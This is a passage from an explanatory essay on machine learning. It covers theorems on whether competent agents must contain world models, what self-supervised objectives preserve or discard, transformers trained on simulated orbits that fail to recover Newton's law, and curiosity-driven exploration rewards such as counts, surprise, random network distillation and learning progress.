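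The bound is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, at depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. Such an event has only a 39% chance of happening in 50 tries, so an agent that thought it impossible would make the same choices as one that knew the truth. An agent with limited competence only needs to know about the more common transitions. If the kitchen robot's pans rarely catch fire, it could do very well on goals like these without knowing anything about fire.

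Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have a world model. Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could do without internal models because the world is its own best model, and many later systems learn a policy without training an explicit model. If those systems become general enough, their policies will contain a model anyway. The proof shows that the information is in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge list of correct choices for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

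### Agents that only care about the next step

At depth 1 the bound disappears, because n − 1 is zero. This could be a weakness in the proof, so Richens and colleagues examined this case separately. Their Theorem 2 covers agents that are perfect at goals they must achieve at the next step but may fail at longer ones. It shows that such an agent's choices are not enough to work out a limit on any transition probability.

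If the goal is to have a circle on the next step, the agent only has to press the button that is more likely to produce one. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The proof uses the extreme case in which both buttons do exactly the same thing. Any choice the agent makes is consistent with such a world, and a given outcome could have any probability there. A perfect short-sighted agent therefore doesn't need a world model, though it may have one.

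This supports the incentive argument for many ordinary tasks. A network that sorts photographs is scored on each answer and then given an unrelated photograph. Much like the short-sighted agent, it doesn't affect what comes next and never has to carry out a sequence of steps. A perfect score wouldn't show that it had learned how anything in the photographs behaves.

### An experiment with 20 states

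Richens and colleagues tried their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. Each agent first learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. A simplified version of the procedure then asked it to choose between goals, and estimated the transition probabilities from its answers. These are the average errors, over ten agents for each amount of experience:

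| Steps of experience | Goals up to 10 deep | Up to 50 deep | Up to 600 deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped only up to a point, because a researcher can't extract knowledge that the agent doesn't have. An error of 0.031 is about as low as one could hope for. The agent's 10,000 steps allowed about 100 tries at each of the 100 combinations of state and action, and an estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

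Every agent also failed completely on some goals at every depth, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The average error still stayed low, so decent average performance seems to be enough in practice.

However, each of these agents had already built an explicit world model from its wandering and used it to choose actions. The extraction procedure didn't use that model, so the experiment is a fair test of whether an agent's choices reveal its model. But it doesn't show whether an agent that started without a model would develop one by training on goals.

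### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Richens and colleagues list the need for full observation as one of its limits. In 2026, several papers relaxed these assumptions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin for every either-or goal would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about its world. The guarantee is also looser. For a probability of 0.5, with δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

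Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. One can have the agent choose between aiming for one success and aiming for a certain number of failures in a row. If an agent that chooses perfectly prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but one success to eight failures in a row, then the chance of success is between about 0.19 and 0.20.

More oddly, the result extends to agents that see only part of their world, even if every state looks the same to them. This works because the goals refer to the true states, and after the opening choice the agent can achieve them by moving at random, without knowing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can see, an optimal agent in such a world wouldn't need the true probabilities. The result might also fail if slow success counted for less.

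Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows for randomness and partial observation, and requires only good performance on average. The proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose a series of actions leads to some observation 80% of the time. An agent that always bets on that observation wins 80% of the time. An agent that bets the wrong way on a tenth of occasions wins 74% of the time, which is 7.5% less than the best possible. So an agent whose average shortfall is small can't often bet the wrong way, except on events whose probability is close to 50%.

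The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose an agent sees whether someone puts a ball in a box, which is then closed and looks the same either way. Shaking the box makes it rattle 80% of the time with the ball inside and 20% of the time without it. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it has to bet the same way in both on whether a shake will cause a rattle, and its average shortfall is 37.5% however it bets. An agent that does better must remember something about the ball.

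An agent that knows an event has a 60% chance will make the same simple bet as one that knows it has a 90% chance, so the bet doesn't reveal the exact probability. To recover it, Nayebi compares the event with a series of lotteries that have known odds.

The results so far concern new goals in an unchanged world. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that copes with enough changes to the environment must have learned a causal model, which is more than a table of transitions. If roughness and redness in the drawings always go together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it would need to know once somebody started repainting the drawings.

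### Where the breadth comes from

The theorems assume competence at as many goals as the extraction needs. As Nayebi notes, that number grows with the number of tries per goal, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of states. For the eight drawings, with 50 tries per goal, this is 50 × 2 × 64 = 6,400 goals, or 50 for each entry in the table. That is a small fraction of all the goals one could set in that world. The best thing about the reply is that a manageable set of simple tasks can require knowledge that would in principle be enough for every task.

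But each of the 6,400 goals is about a particular entry, and the agent's knowledge is broad because together they cover the whole table. The depth of the goals determines how accurate that knowledge has to be. An agent with goals only about shape, however deep, could be as wrong about colour as the one that planned for a shape reward. Nayebi accepts that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations its goals never test.

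Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents meet the broad version of the condition. Suppose an imperfect agent chooses by a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal. For any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows. Greater depth therefore can't make up for a poor failure rate indefinitely, because the rate won't hold as goals get deeper. In their view, agents know only parts of their world and often succeed with "a completely wrong model of irrelevant dynamics".

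They guarantee, for one transition at a time, that an agent that does well on goals testing that transition has an accurate estimate of it. For a probability of 0.5, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.037, half the bound from Richens and colleagues. However, their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm what an agent knows only where the tester already knows that probability. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that an agent competent on a fixed distribution of tasks must have a partial world model, but only if the tasks have some depth.

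The theorems also show only what an agent must know if it is already competent. The incentive argument is about training, which starts with an agent that isn't competent and rewards it for something. The proofs don't show that training on one goal will make an agent good at thousands of others. Researchers can train an agent on many goals at once, including goals it sets for itself, but then its broad competence comes from the variety of goals.

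Silver and colleagues would probably answer that pursuing one goal in a rich world requires pursuing many others. A squirrel driven only by hunger still has to find food, hide it, remember where it is and avoid being eaten over the course of a year. This seems right, so an agent with one reward can be under pressure to learn a great deal. But what it has reason to learn depends on its sub-goals. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would have good reason to learn about tides, but much less reason to learn about anything that never affects the supply of pebbles.

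Training may also fail to find knowledge that would raise the reward, because networks often rely on an easy clue and neglect a better one, as the experiments on shortcuts showed. Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they say it is possible to construct environments in which learning fails. Richens and colleagues think that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

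Silver and colleagues don't expect an agent to do all this from the reward signal alone. They think predicting observations can't be enough for intelligence, because a prediction doesn't tell an agent what to do. But they suggest that an effective agent may learn to predict its observations and use the predictions to get more reward.

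## What does predicting unlabelled data teach, and what does it leave out?

If training reinforces only what the objective requires, an obvious remedy is an objective that requires a lot. A label such as "dog" gives a network one small thing to get right about a photograph, but the photograph itself contains thousands of other possible targets. For example, if one corner is covered, the network can be trained to predict the hidden pixels. Self-supervised learning gets its targets this way.

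Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people and animals learn mostly through self-supervised learning. If intelligence were a cake, he wrote, self-supervised learning would be the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, a blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), quotes him and takes up the idea.

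### Four ways to make a target

In next-word prediction, a network reads a text up to some point and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. If p was 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if p was 1/8, the loss is 3 bits.

Masked prediction hides parts of the input at any position, and the network predicts them from what lies on both sides. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, used this method on recordings such as sensor readings. They hid 40% of the segments and scored the network on its squared error.

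This is harder with photographs. Nobody could guess the position of each blade of grass in a hidden patch of lawn, but the loss includes the error for every blade. LeCun thought self-supervised learning had progressed more slowly on images and video than on text because it is hard to represent probabilities over so many continuous values.

Matching two views trains a network without requiring it to predict pixels. The trainer makes two copies of a photograph, changes them with augmentations such as cropping, blurring or shifting the colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar representations. A network could get perfect agreement by giving every photograph the same representation, which would be useless, so all such methods add something that keeps representations different from one another.

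LeCun's own proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), combines masking with matching. The network predicts the representation of the hidden part from the representation of the rest. If its representations leave out the positions of the blades of grass, it never has to predict them. As with matching, something must stop the network from giving every input the same representation. To prevent this, Major and colleagues compute the targets with a slowly changing copy of the network and penalize representations that vary too little.

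The freedom to leave out blades of grass is also the freedom to leave out something that a later task will need.

### Why the next word covers so many tasks

Text records people doing many tasks. A receipt ends with a total, so a network that can add will give the right number a higher probability than one that can't. Translating helps it predict the French version of each English sentence in a phrasebook. Knowing about baking helps it predict the words after "bake until" in a recipe, which depend on what is being baked. Each of these skills lowers the same prediction loss, without a separate objective for any of them.

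The blog post on AGI safety gives a similar example for film. To predict the next few seconds of a scene with a falling rock, a system has to predict that the rock will stop at the ground. The post also compares good prediction to a lecture on a subject you know well, where you can often finish the professor's sentences.

This remedy doesn't contradict the incentive argument, because learning about almost anything people write about can improve this objective a little. Suppose one word in 10,000 completes a sum, and a network that can't add spreads its guesses evenly over 128 numbers, giving a loss of 7 bits each time. Learning to add would then reduce the average loss by 0.0007 bits per word. That gain is tiny, but in the three-coin example, learning colour gave no gain at all to a network that only had to name shapes.

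The pressure to learn is very uneven, though. A spelling habit that saves a tenth of a bit on one word in a hundred saves 0.001 bits per word on average, which is more than learning addition saves. There is no direct pressure to learn things that people never write down. *The illusion of unsupervised learning*, an essay on machine learning, points out that recipes use words like "peel" and "cut" without describing the hand movements, so they contain too little to train a robot arm from scratch. A network that predicts people's writing well will also predict their mistakes, because its target is what they wrote, whether or not it is true.

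### What survives two views

Two-view training makes it easier to work out exactly what an objective selects. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, analyse an idealised version. The network F turns each altered copy into r numbers, and training maximises the average of

F(copy 1) · F(copy 2)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Across all the images, each of the r numbers must average zero and have a variance of one, and no two may be correlated. These conditions stop the network from giving every image the same representation.

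Luthra and colleagues prove that the best possible network keeps the r features most stable from one copy to the other, regardless of the labels.

Suppose we make two altered copies of one of the eight drawings. Each copy keeps the shape, but has a 10% chance of having its texture redrawn by a coin toss and a 50% chance of having its colour redrawn the same way. Each feature has the value +1 or −1, and its stability is the average product of its values in the two copies. Shape never changes, so its stability is 1. Both copies keep the original texture 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and otherwise their textures are unrelated, so the stability of texture is 0.81. For colour it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

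If the network has three numbers per drawing, it will use them to encode shape, texture, and the combination of the two (a smooth circle or rough square versus a rough circle or smooth square). This combination also has a stability of 0.81, higher than colour's, so the network leaves out colour even though it is visible in the drawings.

A representation helps with a later task to the extent that the task depends on features the network kept. Luthra and colleagues measure this with a quantity B, which runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common, B is the share of the variation in the answers that the best weighted sum of the representation's numbers can explain.

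| Task: name the original drawing's… | Stability across copies | B with three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 1 |
| Texture | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Colour | 0.25 | 0 |

Five numbers would leave room for colour, but colour's B would be only 0.25, because a copy that may have been repainted is poor evidence of the original colour.

B also determines how easy the task is to learn from a few labelled examples. Take the average representation of each of the two classes and draw a line between them. The spread of the classes along that line, relative to the squared distance between the averages, is

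spread = (1 − B) / (2B)

At B = 0.9 this is about 0.06, and the two averages are six standard deviations apart, so the classes hardly overlap. At B = 0.1 it is 4.5, and the averages are two-thirds of a standard deviation apart, so someone classifying new cases from one example of each class would do little better than guessing.

Luthra and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of a simple classifier that assigns each new image to the nearer class average. With B = 0.9, ten numbers per image and 100 labelled examples per class, the error is at most 19%. Adding more examples cannot lower the bound below 1 − B, which here is 10%. At B = 0.1 the bound is at least 90%, which is too high to be useful.

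Their example is a network trained on photographs of faces with randomly shifted colours. It might preserve whether a person is smiling but lose their hair colour, because the shifts change hair colour and leave the smile intact. This example is hypothetical, but they did test the theory on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Some attributes had a B close to 1 with a moderate number of features, but the average over all 40 stayed lower. The trained networks generally preserved more than networks with random weights.

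The formula for the spread matched measurements on separate photographs over more than two orders of magnitude. This match is weak evidence for the selection theory, because the formula holds for any representation that meets the conditions, however the network learned it. A better test is whether one can find the surviving features from pairs of altered copies, without labels. For networks trained on ImageNet, the features found this way gave values of B typically within 0.05 of those measured directly. But the theory describes an ideal network with unlimited data, and real training may stop well short of that.

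### Pretrained or from scratch?

Major and colleagues asked whether what survives is useful. They used seven self-supervised methods to train networks of the same modest design on about 680,000 time series from a public collection, then tested each network on three kinds of task in two ways. In one, they froze the network, trained a simple readout on top, and compared it with the same readout on a frozen network with random weights. In the other, they continued training the whole network on the new task and compared it with a network of the same design trained on that task from scratch.

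The table gives the number of comparisons in which the pretrained network won.

| Later task | Frozen network with simple readout | Whole network trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unusual events | 33 of 35 | 24 of 35 |
| Classifying recordings | 29 of 63 | 42 of 63 |
| Forecasting | 9 of 49 | 3 of 35 |

Pretraining helped most with detecting unusual events, although under two other ways of scoring that task the frozen networks won only 19 times out of 35. It also gave classification a better starting point. It mostly harmed forecasting, even though one of the seven methods was predicting the next stretch of a series.

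The methods also differed in what they left out. LeJEPA, a variant of JEPA, had the highest accuracy on five of the nine classification data sets when the network was frozen, but never beat a random network at forecasting. Major and colleagues suggest that the part of its objective that keeps representations apart separates classes well but discards the smooth point-to-point changes that a forecast has to continue. That fits the theory of two views, in which an objective can be very good for one later task and useless for another.

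Pretraining on the same data as the later task helped forecasting, and it beat pretraining on the public collection in 34 of 49 comparisons. The networks had only eight layers, and the data were tiny compared with the text that language models train on, so the results are weak evidence about whether much larger models would forecast better.

### Good orbits, no law of gravity

The most striking evidence that prediction can leave something out comes from a simulated solar system. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation,

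F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with predicting orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained only to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, with different masses and orbits in each, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next token. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position, and its squared error one step ahead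 was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

Vafa and colleagues then tested what they call the model's inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule a learner tends to settle on when the data leave several rules open. Anyone who learns from a few examples has to extrapolate to the rest, and the extrapolations are evidence of what they assume. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has three steps:

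1. Make many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system. For planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Train a separate copy of the model a little further on each data set, which is called fine-tuning.
3. Check whether the copies give similar answers for situations with similar states and different answers for situations with different states.

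The researchers used 100 data sets of 100 examples each and compared the copies with an "oracle" that received the true state. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force. On our own solar system, given 1% of the true forces, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all nonsense. One was

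F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance or on the second mass. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times. This shows that the search could have found the law, but the oracle had a big advantage, since it began with the right variables and the model had to work them out from positions.

In a smaller test, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received full orbits with ten force values and were asked for the others, without being told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor.

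Experiments with the board game Othello gave Vafa and colleagues a clue to what the orbit model had learned instead. They trained models to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, and nearly all the moves these models ranked highest were legal. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The models tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as if they were the same. This resembles the planning agent that could be wrong about colour without doing any worse. Next-move prediction rewards knowing which moves are possible, so it does little to teach a model to distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

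Pretraining was still useful. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves got 95.6% right when the later task was to say which colour had more pieces on the board, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. So a model can learn a lot that transfers to other tasks without learning the compact rule a scientist would look for.

### Two replies about the orbits

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the bins were represented. Each of the 7,000 bins started with a random list of numbers as its representation, so the network initially had no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the model's map of space was rough, and a network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it can't measure distance.

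Liu and colleagues instead gave a network continuous coordinates for simpler orbits around a fixed sun, and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They varied how many past positions the network could see. To test what it had represented, they used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. They scored the probe with R², the share of variation explained.

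| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network saw many past positions, it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, but when it saw only two, it had to compute something like Newton's force. A transformer can therefore represent the force, but the network that saw more positions predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction alone thus favoured fitting ellipses, and the network computed the force precisely only when people withheld the positions that made ellipses easy to fit.

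The other reply, made by Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, is that the test itself is flawed, because fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with the pretrained network frozen. A linear probe on one of its later layers predicted the force on 50 unfamiliar test sets with a correlation of 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The same kind of probe applied directly to the raw positions got 0.45, so the frozen network's result depended partly on what the network had computed from them. They traced the damage to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning weakened the encoding of speed and distance. In their version of the fine-tuning data every star had the same mass, which they think encouraged the network to drop quantities it had needed for the wider data.

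This is a good reason not to read the nonsense formulas as proof that the network contained nothing about force. I am also wary of the 0.91, because they chose which layer to read by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which probably inflates it.

The narrow data are also a better explanation for the failure on our own solar system than for the failure on thousands of simulated systems, where the masses varied.

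The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that a probe can find many quantities in a network without showing which ones the network uses. Force can be readable from a frozen network even if the same network, given a new task, learns some other rule. Whether force is readable matters more to someone who plans to build a force predictor on top of the frozen network, while the rule it learns matters more to someone who plans to fine-tune it on a small data set.

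Models that predict images have similar gaps. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video generators whose training included no explicit physics. When an object started from rest at an angle of 60 degrees, the Wan model made it swing, while the Hunyuan model left it hanging motionless. After training on computer-drawn lamps, Wan also made a lamp in a real photograph swing with timing that matched the equation of motion.

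Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied models that predict their own next representation after an action, including a JEPA-style model trained without reward. Even in very simple test worlds, such as a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, none of the models followed the true dynamics faithfully, and those that learned from images had particular trouble with velocity. Predicting representations lets a network ignore fine detail, such as individual blades of grass, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep important information, such as the speed of the pole.

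### Is any of this unsupervised?

*The illusion of unsupervised learning* argues that people still supervise all of this learning, because they choose the data, the network design and the prediction problem, and each choice affects the result. The essay counts next-word prediction as supervised learning whose answers are already in the data. It extends the argument to people, who pick up a new video game quickly because experience and evolution have already taught them what doors are for.

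Much of this is right, because people's choices do affect what a network learns. Whoever shifts the colours of the face photographs has decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that hair colour doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues got either a Keplerian or a Newtonian model by changing how much past data the network received. Networks pretrained on artificial time series, from a generator that people wrote, beat networks pretrained on the same number of real series in 37 of 63 classification comparisons. LeCun also called the word "unsupervised" "totally misleading", arguing that self-supervised learning uses far more feedback than the alternatives.

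But if every influence counts as supervision, the word no longer distinguishes labelling a million photographs by breed of dog from deciding to crop them. Labelling requires knowing the answer for every photograph, whereas cropping requires only a rough judgement that it doesn't change what matters, which someone can make without knowing the later tasks. A network that learned from cropped faces and later proved good at detecting smiles still learned without a task, because nobody had specified that task.

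The objection does show that such objectives aren't neutral. There may also be too much in the world for any system to learn all of it, as noted in the blog post on AGI safety. An entomologist and a botanist can learn quite different things from the same picture of a garden because their interests direct their attention. An agent that explores has to decide where to look, unlike a network trained on a fixed collection, which can't choose its next picture.

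## How can an agent be rewarded for learning itself?

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, compares an agent that decides where to look to a scientist choosing experiments or a baby choosing toys. Curiosity rewards guide that choice by paying the agent for going where it can learn. In most versions the agent adds up two rewards:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

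The number β sets the weight of curiosity. A purely curious agent gets no extrinsic reward at all.

Curiosity should help most when extrinsic reward is rare. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) gives the example of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player gets no reward until it finds an object or an exit. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so it has almost no reward to learn from. An extrinsic reward such as a gold coin is worth the same on the hundredth visit as on the first, but curiosity reward should fade as the agent learns.

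### Counting visits

The simplest curiosity reward counts how often the agent has been somewhere. If N(s) is the number of visits to a place s, a common bonus is

reward = 1 / √N(s)

so the first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. This works in a small maze. A robot with a camera, however, almost never gets exactly the same picture twice, so every count stays at one and every picture earns the full bonus.

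*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) dealt with this by using a density model, which gives each picture a probability based on the pictures so far and treats similar pictures alike. Let ρ be the probability of a picture before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If two of the first 100 pictures were of the same door, ρ is 2/100. Seeing the door once more raises ρ to 3/101, and the formula gives 2, the true count. When another look barely changes the probability, N̂ is large and the picture counts as familiar. The bonus therefore measures how much one more example changes a model, which is close to measuring learning. The method needs a good density model that is updated with every new picture, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*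 (2022) calls pseudo-counts hard to approximate in practice.

Plain counts don't measure whether there is anything to learn. A screen that shows ten random digits side by side has ten billion possible pictures. After a million looks, only about 50 would be repeats, so an agent rewarded for new pictures could keep earning reward there for its whole lifetime. Rewarding changes in a density model would work better, because once the model had learned that the digits were random, one more look would hardly change it.

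### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, earned reward for prediction error. In its modern form this is surprise, the loss from next-word prediction applied to whatever the agent observes next:

reward = −ln p(next observation | current observation, action)

Schmidhuber later admitted that this reward assumed, optimistically, that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

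Imagine an agent in a corridor with a screen at one end and a room at the other. The screen shows a new random digit from 0 to 9 each time the agent looks. The room has a 7 painted on the wall. At first the agent gives each digit a probability of 1/10 in both places, so its surprise at either is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, equal to about 1.44 bits.) Suppose that after n visits to the room the agent gives the 7 a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 10).

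| Visits so far | Surprise in the room | Improvement from one more visit to the room | Surprise at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.32 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.0008 | 2.30 |

As an agent that seeks surprise learns to predict the room, its reward from the room falls, as it should. Its reward from the screen stays at 2.3 nats, because no predictor has better than a 1/10 chance of guessing what the screen shows next, so the agent ends up watching the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

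In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a simulated maze of nine rooms, added an action that changed the channel, and gave the agent extrinsic reward only for reaching the far room. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training. An agent can be distracted this way without real randomness, because a weak predictor, or one that can't see enough of its surroundings, also keeps making errors. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which a very short program can produce but which looks like noise to a simple statistical learner.

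One defence is to predict only some features of the next picture. Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2017 to train a network to guess, from the pictures before and after, which action the agent took. Leaves moving in the background don't help with that guess, so the network has no incentive to represent them. The reward is then the error in predicting these features:

reward = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

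Here φ(x′) is the network's representation of the next picture, and f predicts that representation from the current picture x and the action a. This filter may also remove important things that the agent can't affect, such as the weather.

The action filter also has trouble when the agent controls the source of the noise. If pressing a button changes a TV channel, the change on the screen is excellent evidence of which button the agent pressed, so the filter should let it through. Hou, An and Du (2025) tested this kind of noise in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* with a simulated car in a valley, adding an action that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. An agent with the action filter reached about 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed without the extra action and 13% with it.

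### Telling noise from ignorance

The agent needs a reward that is high where it is ignorant and low where nobody could know more. Random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gets part of the way by changing what the agent predicts. It passes each picture through a network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to copy the output:

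reward = ‖random network(x′) − copy(x′)‖²

The copy is usually accurate for pictures like those it has trained on and inaccurate for new kinds. The random network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the target contains no noise. A screen showing a single digit has only ten possible pictures, and the copy soon learns them all. Full-screen static is harder because the copy is never trained on the same picture twice. In the car test, the noisy action cut this method's coverage from 46% to 28%.

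Another approach trains several predictors and uses their disagreement as the reward:

reward = variance of f₁(x, a), f₂(x, a), …

At the single-digit screen, the best guess is 4.5, and its average squared error stays at 8.25. But if each predictor guesses the average of its own n digits, the variance between predictors is about 8.25/n. After 100 looks it is 0.08, and it keeps falling. The predictors still disagree about an unexplored room, so an agent rewarded for this variance goes there instead. Leaving the screen takes time, though, and an agent with this reward covered 91% of the car's world without noise but 61% with it.

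Information gain gets at the distinction more directly. The agent keeps a probability for every way the world might work, and its reward is how far an observation changes those probabilities:

reward = KL( beliefs after the observation ‖ beliefs before it )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. An agent that knows the room has a fixed number, but not which one, gains 2.3 nats from its first look and nothing from its second. If it knows that the screen is random, it gains nothing from looking there, even the first time, although its surprise on a first look is the same in both places.

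For information gain to reward learning, the beliefs have to be about the world's rules rather than its present state. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda on how such rewards fail, considers information gain about the present state. A fair die then gives a reward of ln 6, about 1.8 nats, at every throw, because each throw reveals which face is up. By the same calculation, the single-digit screen gives 2.3 nats at every look, so the agent goes back to watching the television.

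### Paying for improvement

Learning progress rewards the fall in error. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and a colleague divided a robot's possible situations into regions and estimated the progress in each, roughly as

progress in a region = average error some time ago − average error lately

A robot can be rewarded for learning itself by giving it reward when its prediction error falls. It gets no reward for watching a blank ceiling, where its error stays low, or an unpredictable television, where its error stays high. It might get reward for watching its own arm, if its error there is falling.

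Hou and colleagues built a version for neural networks. A second network learns to estimate how large the predictor's error was before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. They tested it on pictures of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random other digit. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. Another method, which estimated the noise and subtracted it, took about 400 steps and for a while gave more reward for the random digit. In the car test, adding noise reduced coverage only from 77% to 67%. Several other methods, including disagreement, had covered about 90% without noise, so rewarding learning progress seems to make an agent hard to distract but reduce its exploration somewhat.

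An agent that doesn't yet know that the digits on the screen are equally likely can learn this, but a careless measure exaggerates how much it learns. Suppose it uses the same counting rule as in the room and has seen every digit ten times in 100 looks, so it gives each one a probability of 10%. If a 4 comes up next, the rule raises the probability of a 4 to 12/111, or 10.8%. The agent is now 0.078 nats better at predicting the 4 it has just seen, which is about 100 times the reward from the room at that stage. But its probabilities were right before the update and are slightly wrong after it, so its average improvement at predicting the next random digit is just below zero. This false reward shrinks to roughly 9 divided by the number of looks, so the screen eventually stops attracting the agent.

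Falling error can also be a poor sign of learning, because networks sometimes make no visible progress for a long time and then suddenly improve, or get worse before they get better. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, therefore look at the network's weights. They keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, and score an observation by how strongly its own gradient acts on weights that are already changing in a consistent direction. Noise pushes the weights one way and then another, so its effects mostly cancel. When they redrew up to 75% of the labels on a set of images at random each time, an agent with a surprise reward chose the noisiest images. Their agent divided its time almost evenly, which is better than seeking out noise but doesn't avoid it. In a test without this noise, their measure changed the order in which the agent studied the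 images but didn't make it learn faster than choosing images at random.

Schmidhuber's most general proposal is compression progress. The agent stores everything it has ever observed and looks for shorter programs that can reproduce that history. Its reward is the number of bits saved:

reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the length of the compressed history. Newton's law of gravitation is a short formula that saves a huge number of bits in a record of falling apples. An agent in a dark room has a history that is already as short as it can get, and one in front of white noise has a history that nothing can shorten, so both get bored. Schmidhuber applies the idea to music too. A song you've just heard ten times has nothing left to compress, and a very strange one may have no pattern you can find, so the most interesting song is somewhere in between.

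All these rewards are cheap to define, but some are very expensive to compute.

| Reward | What the single-digit screen pays in the end | What the agent has to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Nothing | A tally of every picture, or a density model |
| Surprise | 2.3 nats a look | One predictor |
| Random network distillation | Nothing | One fixed network and one trained copy |
| Disagreement | Nothing | Several predictors |
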